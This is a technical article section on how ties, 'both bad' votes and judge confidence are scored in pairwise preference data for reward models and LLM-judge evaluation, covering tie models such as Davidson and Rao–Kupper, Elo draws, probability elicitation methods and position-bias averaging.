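The two treatments have different effects on the reward model. For an even label, the training loss is

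$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p),$$

where p is the predicted probability that the first clip wins. The loss is 0.92 at p = 0.8 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5, so every even label pushes the predicted rewards of the two clips together. A discarded pair exerts no push. If the researchers had stored "unable to compare" as 0.5, they would have taught the model that those clips were equally good. They also note that ties carry significant information for the reward model as long as they aren't too common.

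Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, offers two kinds of tie. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations, each recorded as a win for one model, a "tie" or "both_bad". The older rating code scored both kinds of tie as 0.5, according to a user who quotes it in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user suggests counting "both are bad" as a loss against a hypothetical perfect AI.

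LMArena has since replaced that code with Arena-Rank, an open-source package that powers its leaderboards and fits a Bradley–Terry model. The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so tie and "both bad" votes must be processed somehow before the model is fitted, but neither the package's announcement nor Arena's *FAQ* explains how. On the site, if a conversation continues after either vote, each of the next models receives the answer from its own side as context. After a win, both receive the winning answer.

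In May 2026, Arena's leaderboards began counting votes from battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats with a single model, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Users can favour one of the models or skip the vote, and Arena doesn't use the skips, so the votes it counts from this source include no ties.

Other projects assign different numbers to the same labels. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from Arena's votes, a tie is 0.5 and "both bad" is 0, the same as a loss. That is reasonable for scoring one model at a time, but read as c(A,B), the 0 would mean full confidence that B is better. Swapping the models would give 0 again, whereas a coherent confidence would become 1. An arena tool from NVIDIA puts five grades of preference on a scale from 0 to 1 and handles "both bad" separately by lowering both models' ratings.

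Separate labels only help if each has one meaning. The annotation guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) defines "Tie" as two equally good responses and tells annotators that they needn't force a preference. Its fourth label, "Both bad / cannot judge", covers both pairs of wrong answers, which the annotator may have understood, and items that nobody could judge reliably.

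### Ties as a third outcome

A statistical model can also predict ties instead of counting them as half-wins. The two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model date from around 1970.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assume a threshold. The judge perceives the difference between the two log-strengths with noise and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than ln θ, where θ is at least 1:

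$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + \theta s_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_B}{s_B + \theta s_A}.$$

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson (1970) instead gives a tie its own weight, proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}.$$

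The tie parameter ν is 0 if ties never happen and grows as they become more common. For strengths of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the weights are 4 for a win, 2 for a tie and 1 for a loss. Dividing by their sum of 7 gives probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

If we count each tie as half a win, A's score is 0.571 + 0.143 = 0.714. Under a Bradley–Terry model, this score implies a strength ratio of 0.714 to 0.286, or 2.5 to 1, although the true ratio is 4 to 1. More ties compress the estimate further. With ν = 4, the same true ratio is estimated as 1.6 to 1.

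Dropping the ties would recover the right ratio here, because 0.571 to 0.143 is 4 to 1, but it would not under Rao and Kupper's model. With θ = 2, that model has two equally strong answers tie a third of the time, as Davidson's does with ν = 1, but the two models give different probabilities when the answers are unequal in strength.

| Model (strengths 4 and 1) | Win | Tie | Loss | Odds with half-wins | Odds without ties |
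|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 2.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 3.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

If judges have a threshold for declaring a winner, dropping ties exaggerates the gap between two answers, because the weaker answer's wins tend to be narrower and a larger share of them become ties. There is no neutral way to remove ties from a dataset, since counting them as half-wins and deleting them both depend on assumptions about why judges declare ties.

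Davidson's model implies that the square of the tie rate, divided by the product of the win and loss rates, equals ν² for every pair. An analyst can check whether this ratio is roughly constant across pairs of systems. If it is much higher for some prompts than others, ties depend on the prompt as well as on the systems' strengths.

### Whether a draw should pull two ratings together

Leaderboards that update after every vote often borrow the Elo system from chess, in which a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. Before each battle, the ratings r give A an expected score of

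$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

Afterwards A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. If A is rated 1200 and B 1000, E is 0.76. With K = 32, a draw moves 8.3 points from A to B, and a long enough run of draws would make the ratings equal.

The argument for this rule has four steps:

1. Each model has a single level of ability, which its rating estimates.
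2. Models of similar ability draw more often than models of different ability.
3. So a draw between models with different ratings is evidence that their abilities are closer than the ratings imply.
4. Ratings should follow the evidence, so a draw should narrow the gap.

The second step is the doubtful one, because the difficulty of an arena contest depends largely on the user's query. A weak model can name the capital of Australia as well as a strong one can, so a draw on that query is likely even if the models differ greatly in strength.

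Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the rule on three collections of arena votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that process images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of each. Using Elo and three other rating systems, the researchers predicted each battle in order from the current ratings, then updated the ratings. They compared this with a version that still predicted draws but skipped the update after each one.

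Skipping rating updates for draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 0.7 per cent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 per cent for TrueSkill. Omitting the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data. It also did not come from predicting draws less well. Tang and colleagues varied how close two ratings had to be before the system predicted a draw, and skipping draw updates gave a better trade-off throughout.

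They had GPT-4.1 score the queries from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5 to find out what draws depend on. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. Most other scores made no significant difference, though the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. Across all 106,000 text battles, the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew. Draws became slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

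The gains are small. On the search battles, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. One model produced the ratings of difficulty and subjectivity, using a sample of one dataset. Tang and colleagues treat draws as one class. If that class mixes "tie" with "both bad", difficult queries could produce fewer "tie" verdicts and more "both bad" verdicts, and neither change would be visible in the total.

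Skipping draws might instead improve predictions by removing a bad coding, even if draws are informative. The half-win example shows that coding a draw as 0.5 makes the gap between two models look too small, even when Davidson's model is exactly right and closer models do draw more often. TrueSkill, which has an explicit margin for draws, gained least from skipping them, which fits this explanation.

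The flat relation between draws and rating gaps is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, equally strong models draw 33 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for models with strengths of 2 to 1 and 29 per cent for 4 to 1. The last two rates are 0.96 and 0.86 times the rate for equal models. Differences this small would be hard to see except among the most unequal pairs, where Tang and colleagues saw one.

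Where models differ more widely in strength, closely matched pairs do tend to tie more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the leading model's margin. In half of its well-sampled arena pairs, the better model won at least 82 per cent of the decisive votes, which corresponds to a strength ratio of about 4.6 to 1.

So the second step of the argument is true but often weak, and its weight should depend on the query. Davidson's model shows how, if we let ν vary from query to query. For two models with strengths 4 and 1, counting a draw as half a win pulls their log-strengths together with a log-likelihood slope of 0.30. Treating the draw as a third outcome reduces the slope to 0.21 when ν = 1. On a query so easy that ν = 10, these models would draw 80 per cent of the time, and the slope for a draw is only 0.06. Skipping every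 draw is a reasonable approximation for such queries, but on a hard query it discards some evidence that the models are close.

### How the format changes the tie rate

The number of ties also depends heavily on the judging method. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8 per cent of the pairs tied, compared with only 3.9 per cent when it compared the answers directly and could reply A, B or TIE.

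Most of the ties from separate scoring came from rounding. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so many answers of different quality received the same one. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer had a higher reference score. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9 per cent of them, and 78.5 per cent of its verdicts were correct. It could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not record. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3 per cent for small gaps in the reference scores to 94.1 per cent for large ones.

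Direct comparison was much better than separate scoring for choosing the better of two answers. It achieved 61.2 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, while separate scoring achieved 21.1 per cent. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs matched a helpful answer with a deliberately bad one.

Direct comparison, however, seems to produce too few ties. Landesberg's percentages imply that about 520 of the pairs that tied on separate scores also tied on the reference scores, and that direct comparison called at most about 200 of these a tie. It must therefore have named a winner in at least 60 per cent of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* similarly found unstable winners among nearly equal answers. The 3.9 per cent tie rate from direct comparison is therefore no better an estimate of how often answers are equally good than the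 59.8 per cent from separate scores.

A judge can also produce "ties" when it has no option to declare one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages, and the two in each pair always came from different classes (best, acceptable or unacceptable). The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one passage each time. The researchers counted a tie when a model chose a different passage after the order was switched.

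By this definition, 24 to 45 per cent of pairs tied. Nearly a third tied even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time, so the main failure was inconsistency between orders. Models chose the worse passage in both orders less often, in 4 to 10 per cent of all pairs.

Yu and colleagues interpret the contradictions as cases in which the model treats both passages as equally relevant. This has some support, because contradictions were more frequent when the passages were closer in grade. But in about 75 per cent of the contradictory pairs, the model put more than 0.95 on its choice in both orders, whereas a model that treated the passages as equal should have been close to 0.5 each time. The order of the passages seems instead to have outweighed the difference between them,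 and the average of 0.5 hides two confident, incompatible choices. The results from these four models don't show whether much larger ones would do the same on such unequal pairs.

### Forced choice or ties

The argument for forced choice is that undecided judges may still have some idea which response is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* argues that ties don't help establish which of two models is better, so they reduce the number of useful votes. If one model wins 56 per cent of decisive votes, the paper's formula gives about 731 decisive votes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 21 per cent of all votes are ties, an evaluator needs to collect about 930 votes in total.

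Whether forcing a choice corrects this compression depends on how people choose when they would rather declare a tie. In the Davidson example, 28.6 per cent of judges declare a tie. If they all toss a coin when forced to choose, A wins 71.4 per cent of votes on average, the same compressed figure that half-wins give, but with random noise added. If they choose A as often as the other judges do, A gets 80 per cent and the compression disappears. Landesberg's result for small gaps, 66.3 per cent correct, suggests that judges can tell some near-ties apart, although the judge in that case was free to declare a tie and seldom did.

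If judges with no preference choose by something other than quality, forcing them to choose is worse than tossing a coin. When Arena added votes from ordinary chats, which include no ties, it found a bias towards the model on the left and had to correct for it. These battles differ from Arena's usual ones in several ways, so the missing ties may not be the cause. But a judge who has no preference and can't declare a tie can easily fall back on the position of the answers. Showing every pair in both orders cancels a constant position bias on average.

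Each judge decides how small a gap must be to count as a tie, so a change in the tie rate may reflect a change of annotators. Large numbers of ties can also mean that a ranking needs more comparisons to become stable. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) reports that 88 per cent of comparisons tied when the outputs of nine text classifiers were rounded to 0 or 1. With ties counted as half-wins, many models were hard to distinguish without a great many comparisons. On another dataset, where about two-thirds of comparisons tied, the ranking was stable.

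A close aggregate result is different from a tie. If 500 votes fail to show a significant difference between two models, the models may be equally good, or 500 votes may have been too few. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that in 17.6 per cent of arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the winner received no more than 60 per cent of those votes, a margin that takes hundreds of votes to detect. To claim that two models are equivalent, an evaluator has to show that any gap between them is smaller than a stated size, which usually takes more votes than detecting a large gap.

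Forced choice in both orders is the better format when the only question is which of two similar systems is ahead and there are enough votes for arbitrary choices to average out. It is a poor format for training data, because a reward model will learn from every arbitrary choice between two identical answers. It is also poor for deciding which pairs to send to an expert, because it can hide the undecided judgments, which are the ones the expert should see.

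For these other uses, a short form with separate questions avoids most of the confusion. The judge first records whether it can evaluate the pair, then whether each answer is acceptable, and then which is better, with a tie allowed. Two answers of "Sydney" are recorded as unacceptable and tied, while two unreadable proofs get no comparison. A score of 0.5 then means that the judge could evaluate the pair and found neither answer better.

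## How the number is obtained from a judge

A language model might write "0.7" when asked how confident it is in A, assign a probability of 0.99 to the word "A", and choose A in nine of ten fresh runs. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things. The method used to obtain a score largely determines whether it can represent agreement with a reference, the share of people who prefer A, the strength of a preference, or how often the judge makes the same choice when asked again.

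### Asking the judge for a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a probability and use the number it writes. This works with any model and adds only a few words to its reply. The intended reading of the number depends on the prompt's wording. Most prompts are worded to get the probability that the verdict is correct, which is the reference reading.

What the number means also depends on when the judge is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies models that reason before answering questions, treats confidence before reasoning as the chance that the model can solve the problem, and confidence afterwards as the chance that its particular answer is right. Similarly, a judge that gives a number before comparing two proofs is predicting whether it will judge them correctly, since it has no verdict yet.

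Some prompts have the judge name a winner and add a coarse rating. Landesberg had GPT-5 reply A, B or TIE with a confidence from 1 to 5. Converting this rating to a probability requires checking the verdicts against labelled pairs. If 160 of 200 verdicts rated 4 match the reference, a rating of 4 converts to 0.8, so c(A,B) is 0.8 after a verdict for A and 0.2 after a verdict for B. Ties convert to 0.5 whatever their rating, so the rating is lost. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 directly for the probability that A was better, and these answers were better calibrated than its token probabilities.

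### Reading token probabilities

A language model picks each token, or piece of text, from a probability distribution. If the verdict is a single letter, software can take the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that position and rescale them to add up to 1:

$$c(A,B) = \frac{P(\text{“A”})}{P(\text{“A”}) + P(\text{“B”})}.$$

If the prompt allows a tie, the denominator also includes the tie's probability, and the numerator includes half of it. The method takes one call that generates one token. When the judge writes nothing before the verdict, the result is, almost by definition, how often the model would choose A if it drew its verdict repeatedly from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, the standard setting for randomness.

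Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Constitutional AI* to make training labels without human judges. They showed a model a conversation, two responses and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, and ended the prompt with "The answer is:". They used the rescaled probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as soft labels, which worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

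The probability of the winning token alone is not c(A,B), because that token may be "Tie". In *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the probability of whichever verdict each of nine judges gave, including ties. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.70 on a benchmark of 80 questions, but it called about two-thirds of those comparisons ties, so much of that confidence was in a tie rather than in either answer. They also had to leave out models such as Claude, which did not provide token probabilities.

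Software can also look for the verdict in the wrong place or fail to find it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, recorded a tie whenever a comparison contained no valid verdict token. This default is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it adds another source of 0.5 scores unrelated to the answers. Storing P("A") + P("B") alongside the score helps detect these cases, because a sum of 0.02 means that the model assigned 98% of the probability to other tokens.

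### Repeating the comparison

Without access to token probabilities, a developer can run the comparison n times and count the k runs that choose A. The score is k/n, again the repeat reading, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

If the true value is 0.7, an estimate from ten runs is typically within about 0.14 of it, and one from fifty runs within about 0.06. The number of calls adds up quickly. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* used 50 pairs for each of 190 prompts and queried the judge ten times on every pair, for a total of 95,000 calls.

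The runs must also use a temperature above 0. At 0, a model gives practically the same reply every time, so the share of runs that choose A is nearly always 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature moves the share closer to 0 or 1, because the log-odds of each token choice are divided by the temperature. If a judge that writes only a verdict would choose A 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose A 77 per cent of the time at 0.7. Reports of a repeat frequency therefore need to include the temperature.

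Some developers give the model a different annotator's profile or different example verdicts on each run. The fraction of these simulated annotators who choose A is meant to estimate the share of people who prefer A, but its accuracy depends on how well the model reproduces the differences between real people. A survey of real people measures the share directly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs. Even with 25 judgments per pair, a share of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.09.

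### Scoring each answer separately

The judge can also score A and B in separate calls. The logistic function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c(A,B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/\tau}}.$$

Here s is each answer's score and τ sets how large a difference counts as decisive. This method comes closest to the strength reading, since the judge rates quality and is not asked how sure it is. The result depends heavily on τ. For scores of 80 and 75 out of 100, c(A,B) is 0.99 if τ is 1 and 0.62 if τ is 10. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry model don't require a choice of τ, because training fixes their scale at τ = 1. For other judges, a developer can fit τ to labelled pairs, which moves the number towards the reference reading.

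Separate scoring needs far fewer calls than pairwise comparison when there are many answers. Twenty answers need 20 calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 380. The drawback is that separate scoring produces many ties, as Landesberg found. Token probabilities can break many of these ties. Suppose a judge gives A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives B a 7 with probability 0.8 and a 6 with probability 0.2. The most likely score is 7 for both. But if we draw one score for each, A's is higher 52 per cent of the time and the scores tie the other 48 per cent. Counting ties as half gives c(A,B) = 0.76, and we don't have to choose τ. Wang and colleagues call the underlying comparison the probability of superiority.

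### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts something from the internal activations of a larger one. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the probe is a single linear layer that takes the judge's activations at the last token and estimates the probability that its verdict is correct:

$$\hat{w} = a \cdot h + b, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}.$$

The vector h holds the activations from one of the middle layers, and training chooses a and b to minimize the squared difference between ŵ and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). The researchers used 4,000 labelled pairs, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences. Because the probe is trained to predict whether a verdict matches these labels, its score has the reference reading by construction, and the meaning of the score depends on what the labels mean.

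The probe is separate from the judge whose verdict it assesses, so ŵ can sensibly fall below 0.5. If the judge picks A and the probe gives that verdict a 0.3 chance of being right, c(A,B) is 0.3 and B is more likely to be the right choice. Once trained, the probe takes about a tenth as much compute to run as drawing ten samples. It requires access to the model's hidden states, and a developer who retrains the judge may also have to retrain the probe.

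| Method | Calls for one pair in both orders | Also needs | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 2 | nothing | whatever the question specifies, usually the reference |
| Verdict with a 1–5 rating | 2 | labelled pairs to convert the rating | reference |
| Token probabilities | 2 | access to the probabilities | same judge again |
| Ten repeated samples | 10, five in each order | random sampling | same judge again |
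| Simulated annotators | 2 for each annotator | a realistic set of annotators | share of people |
| Two separate scores | 2, with no order to swap | a value for τ | strength |
| Probe | 2 | hidden states and labelled pairs | reference |

### Averaging over both orders

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, so developers commonly present each pair in both orders and average the two scores. Before averaging, they subtract the second score from 1 so that both scores refer to the same answer. For example, if the judge gives the first-placed answer 0.95 when that is A, and 0.75 when it is B, its two values for c(A,B) are 0.95 and 0.25.

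*BayesJudge* (2026) models why averaging a judge's log-odds over both answer orders helps. The log-odds in favour of answer A are θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when it comes second, where θ is the log-odds without position bias and β is the judge's bias toward the answer shown first. The quality of the answers is the same in both orders, so θ doesn't change, and averaging the two log-odds cancels β.

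The average does not show how large β was. Scores of 0.95 and 0.25 average to 0.60, and so do scores of 0.62 and 0.58. In the first case the judge strongly favours whichever answer it sees first, while in the second it leans slightly towards A in both orders. A user who sends average scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to an expert would treat the two cases alike, although the first needs a less biased judge and the second perhaps a closer look at the answers. Storing half the difference between the scores alongside the average distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.35 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

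Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.72 for the first pair and still 0.60 for the second. If the bias is a constant shift in log-odds, 0.72 is the better estimate, because averaging probabilities pulls the result towards 0.5 when the bias is strong. But the plain average is the safer default, because log-odds give great weight to the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which few judges can be trusted to get right, and they are infinite at 0 and 1.

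The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the verdict. If the judge's scores for A are 0.95 in one order and 0.25 in the other, taking a verdict from each order first gives one vote for each answer, a tie. Averaging first gives 0.60, a win for A. Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures using Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either answer or a tie. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with known preferred answers, accuracy was 56.7 per cent with verdicts first and 73.1 per cent with averaging first. So even when this judge preferred a different answer in each order, the relative strength of its two preferences helped identify the better answer.

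### The mean and the most likely value

A model that writes out its verdict usually reports only the mode of its judgment distribution, which is the most likely value. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can share a mode. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4. Both answers receive a 4, although their mean scores are 4.4 and 3.2.

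Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode using four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. The judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without written reasoning. The tests were the four parts of RewardBench and 1,132 comparisons on which human judges had been unanimous, taken from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Picking the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, scoring method, reasoning setting and test.

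When the judge scores each answer separately, the mode produces many ties, which the mean can break. In this setting, without written reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent and Llama's from 72.2 to 79.3. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, the share of pairs with tied modes rose from 17 to 20 per cent, while the share with tied rounded means fell from 16 to 3.

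When the judge only names a winner, the mean and the mode agree for a single order of the answers, because the answer with more than half the probability wins under either method. The mean's advantage in those tests therefore came from averaging over both orders before choosing a winner. The gain was small for GPT-4o, which rose from 89.7 to 90.5 per cent on RewardBench without reasoning, but very large for some weaker judges. Prometheus rose from 51.5 to 75.4 per cent on MT-Bench when it reasoned before judging.

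Many of the clearest exceptions came from the small judges on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. When Mistral reasoned before naming a winner, using the mean lowered its score from 51.0 to 39.3 per cent. The scoring rule probably explains this drop. A judge that contradicts itself on most pairs gets half a point for each, so it scores near 50 per cent. Averaging produces a definite answer instead, and on these questions Mistral's averaged answers were wrong more often than right.

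The judges in this study date from 2024, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026) reached the same main conclusion in *JudgeMoE*, that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single most likely score. They also found that the best score range varied by judge and dataset, so a developer has to test the range rather than copy it.

### Written reasoning before the verdict

Written reasoning makes the distribution narrower. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama, reasoning reduced the standard deviation in every setting. When GPT-4o named the better of two RewardBench answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving almost no spread for the mean to reflect. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning before judging raised the judges' confidence and reduced their tie rates in all their experiments. They interpret this as a more stable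 and finer-grained evaluation, but higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy rises with it.

Part of the narrowing is mechanical. The judge has usually named the winner in its reasoning before it gives the verdict, so the token probability mostly measures whether the verdict letter will match that reasoning. Suppose a judge's reasoning leads to A in 70 per cent of runs, and the judge always gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. A single run then gives c(A,B) as 0.99 or 0.01. Because the uncertainty is now in which argument the judge produces, it takes an average over many runs to get a value of about 0.70.

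In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that reasoning made their model better at identifying the more harmless response but pushed its labels to nearly 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more, so the team used the narrower range for their main results. These observations were mostly impressions of the models' behaviour, not measured effects.

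Clamping limits the damage from false certainty but does not recover the judge's real uncertainty. Every label above 0.6 becomes 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the better response as only 1.5 times as strong as the other, even when the difference between them is dangerous rather than trivial. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results would recover more of the uncertainty. Bai and colleagues did this with five samples when testing the judge's accuracy, which improved slightly further, but it would have multiplied the computation needed for each training label.

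Evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning makes judges more accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the mean, their judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring tests. When the judges had to name a winner, reasoning usually helped, and without it Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, which asked for a short explanation, and their models were not trained for long reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with a built-in thinking mode, which made them about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench for less than twice the computation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent without written reasoning, although a few of the strongest were as consistent or more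 so on hard comparisons.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of reasoning on confidence depends on the model and the task. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested two versions of one Qwen3 model on grading single student answers. The thinking version was more accurate on chemistry explanations (77.5 against 71.7 per cent), and its stated confidence was better calibrated on them but worse calibrated on two sets of short answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing the amount of reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points and hardly affected calibration. In question answering, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that agreement among repeated samples predicted correctness slightly better with reasoning switched off, though not on every dataset. If reasoning leads a model to the same wrong answer each time, repeated sampling will not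 reveal the mistake. Neither study tested pairwise comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about pairwise judges.

When a judge needs to reason, the best use of a limited budget is probably to run the judge independently a few times in each order and average the results. A judge that does well without reasoning can give a usable token probability in two short calls.

### Human judges

People have no token probabilities to read, so their confidence has to be obtained from stated numbers, ratings or repeated judgments. Repetition is informative but slow. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, a figure uncertain by about ten points either way. Pairs first graded "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers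 tested their models only on pairs graded "much better". A single slight preference can therefore reveal little about how often that person would make the same choice again.

People can also rate their confidence in words. The six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) chose between two coding answers and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. *Command A*'s annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 before comparing them, which helps catch slips. Someone who gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 2 but then prefers B probably chose B by mistake.

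A slider gives an apparently continuous number, but little published evidence shows how people use one to compare model outputs. If the handle starts in the middle, an annotator who never touches it records 0.5, the same score as one who judged the answers equal. The software should hide the handle until the first click, or prevent the annotator from continuing until they have moved it.

Survey respondents who give percentages tend to choose multiples of five or ten, and some say 50 when they mean that they have no idea. Annotators of model outputs probably do the same. Rounding to the nearest tenth shifts a score by at most 0.05, which rarely matters in the middle of the scale. At the ends, it can turn 0.97 into 1, which means certainty, even though the annotator didn't intend that.

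### A complete prompt

The following prompt asks for the reference reading, for a case in which doctors supply the reference labels under forced choice.

> You will read a health question and two answers, A and B. Compare them on one criterion: which answer would better help an adult without medical training to act safely. Ignore length, formatting and the order of the answers.
>
> A doctor has compared the answers on the same criterion and had to name one as better. What is the probability that the doctor named A?
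>
> Reply with a decimal from 0.00 to 1.00. Write 1.00 if you are certain that the doctor named A and 0.00 if you are certain that the doctor named B. Write 0.50 if you understood both answers and think the doctor was equally likely to name either. If you cannot follow the answers well enough to compare them, write UNABLE.
>
> Explain your comparison briefly, then give the number or UNABLE alone on the last line. Two examples of the number format are 0.83 and 0.27.
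>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer A: {first answer}
>
> Answer B: {second answer}

The example scores in the prompt fall on both sides of 0.5 so that neither answer looks like the expected winner. When the software swaps the order of the answers, it must subtract the judge's score from 1. If the score is computed from token probabilities instead, the prompt should ask for a single letter and no explanation.

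Published prompts often leave one of these points unspecified. One template in *Calibrating LLM Judges* sets the confidence scale at 0 to 100, but its example reads "Confidence: 0.85". Software that divides replies by 100 would turn 0.85 into 0.0085, and a reply of "1" could mean 1 per cent or complete certainty. The template also has the judge output only a verdict label at the end, which conflicts with the request for a confidence. It allows a tie but doesn't explain what 85 per cent confidence in a tie would mean.

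In two other templates from that paper, the judge rates how likely its verdict is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 100. The example answer is 50, which is also the lowest confidence a coherent judge should give its own verdict. A judge that misreads the question as confidence in A will answer 10 when it strongly prefers B, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the number alone.

Instructing a judge to ignore the order of the answers can't replace a second run with the answers swapped. Wang and colleagues instructed their judges to avoid any position bias, but the smaller ones still often gave contradictory verdicts after a swap.

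## Turning grades such as "slightly better" into numbers

Many preference datasets record grades in words, so a developer must decide how each grade affects the training loss before a reward model can learn from it. A simple way is to use a fixed table that gives each grade a number. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.95 for the strongest of four grades, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

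### What a fixed table assumes

These numbers are evenly spaced as probabilities, but score gaps in a reward model are log-odds, and on that scale the numbers become 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The step from the second-strongest grade to the strongest is 1.21, almost twice the step below it (0.64). The table therefore assumes something about how annotators use the top grade that the words "better" and "significantly better" neither support nor contradict.

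Some evidence suggests that real grades are unevenly spaced. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, annotators chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with them on 80.7, 67.5, 60.9 and 54.7 per cent of pairs respectively. In log-odds, the gap between the top two grades is 0.70, and the next two gaps are 0.29 and 0.25. These percentages would not make good soft labels, because a more accurate reward model would agree more often, but they suggest that "significantly better" is well separated from the other grades.

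Different groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used one company to grade general, scientific and coding answers and another to grade answers in languages other than English. The first company's grades cluster around "better" in both directions, while the second's cluster around no preference. The first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. A fixed table gives "better" the same value for both companies in either case.

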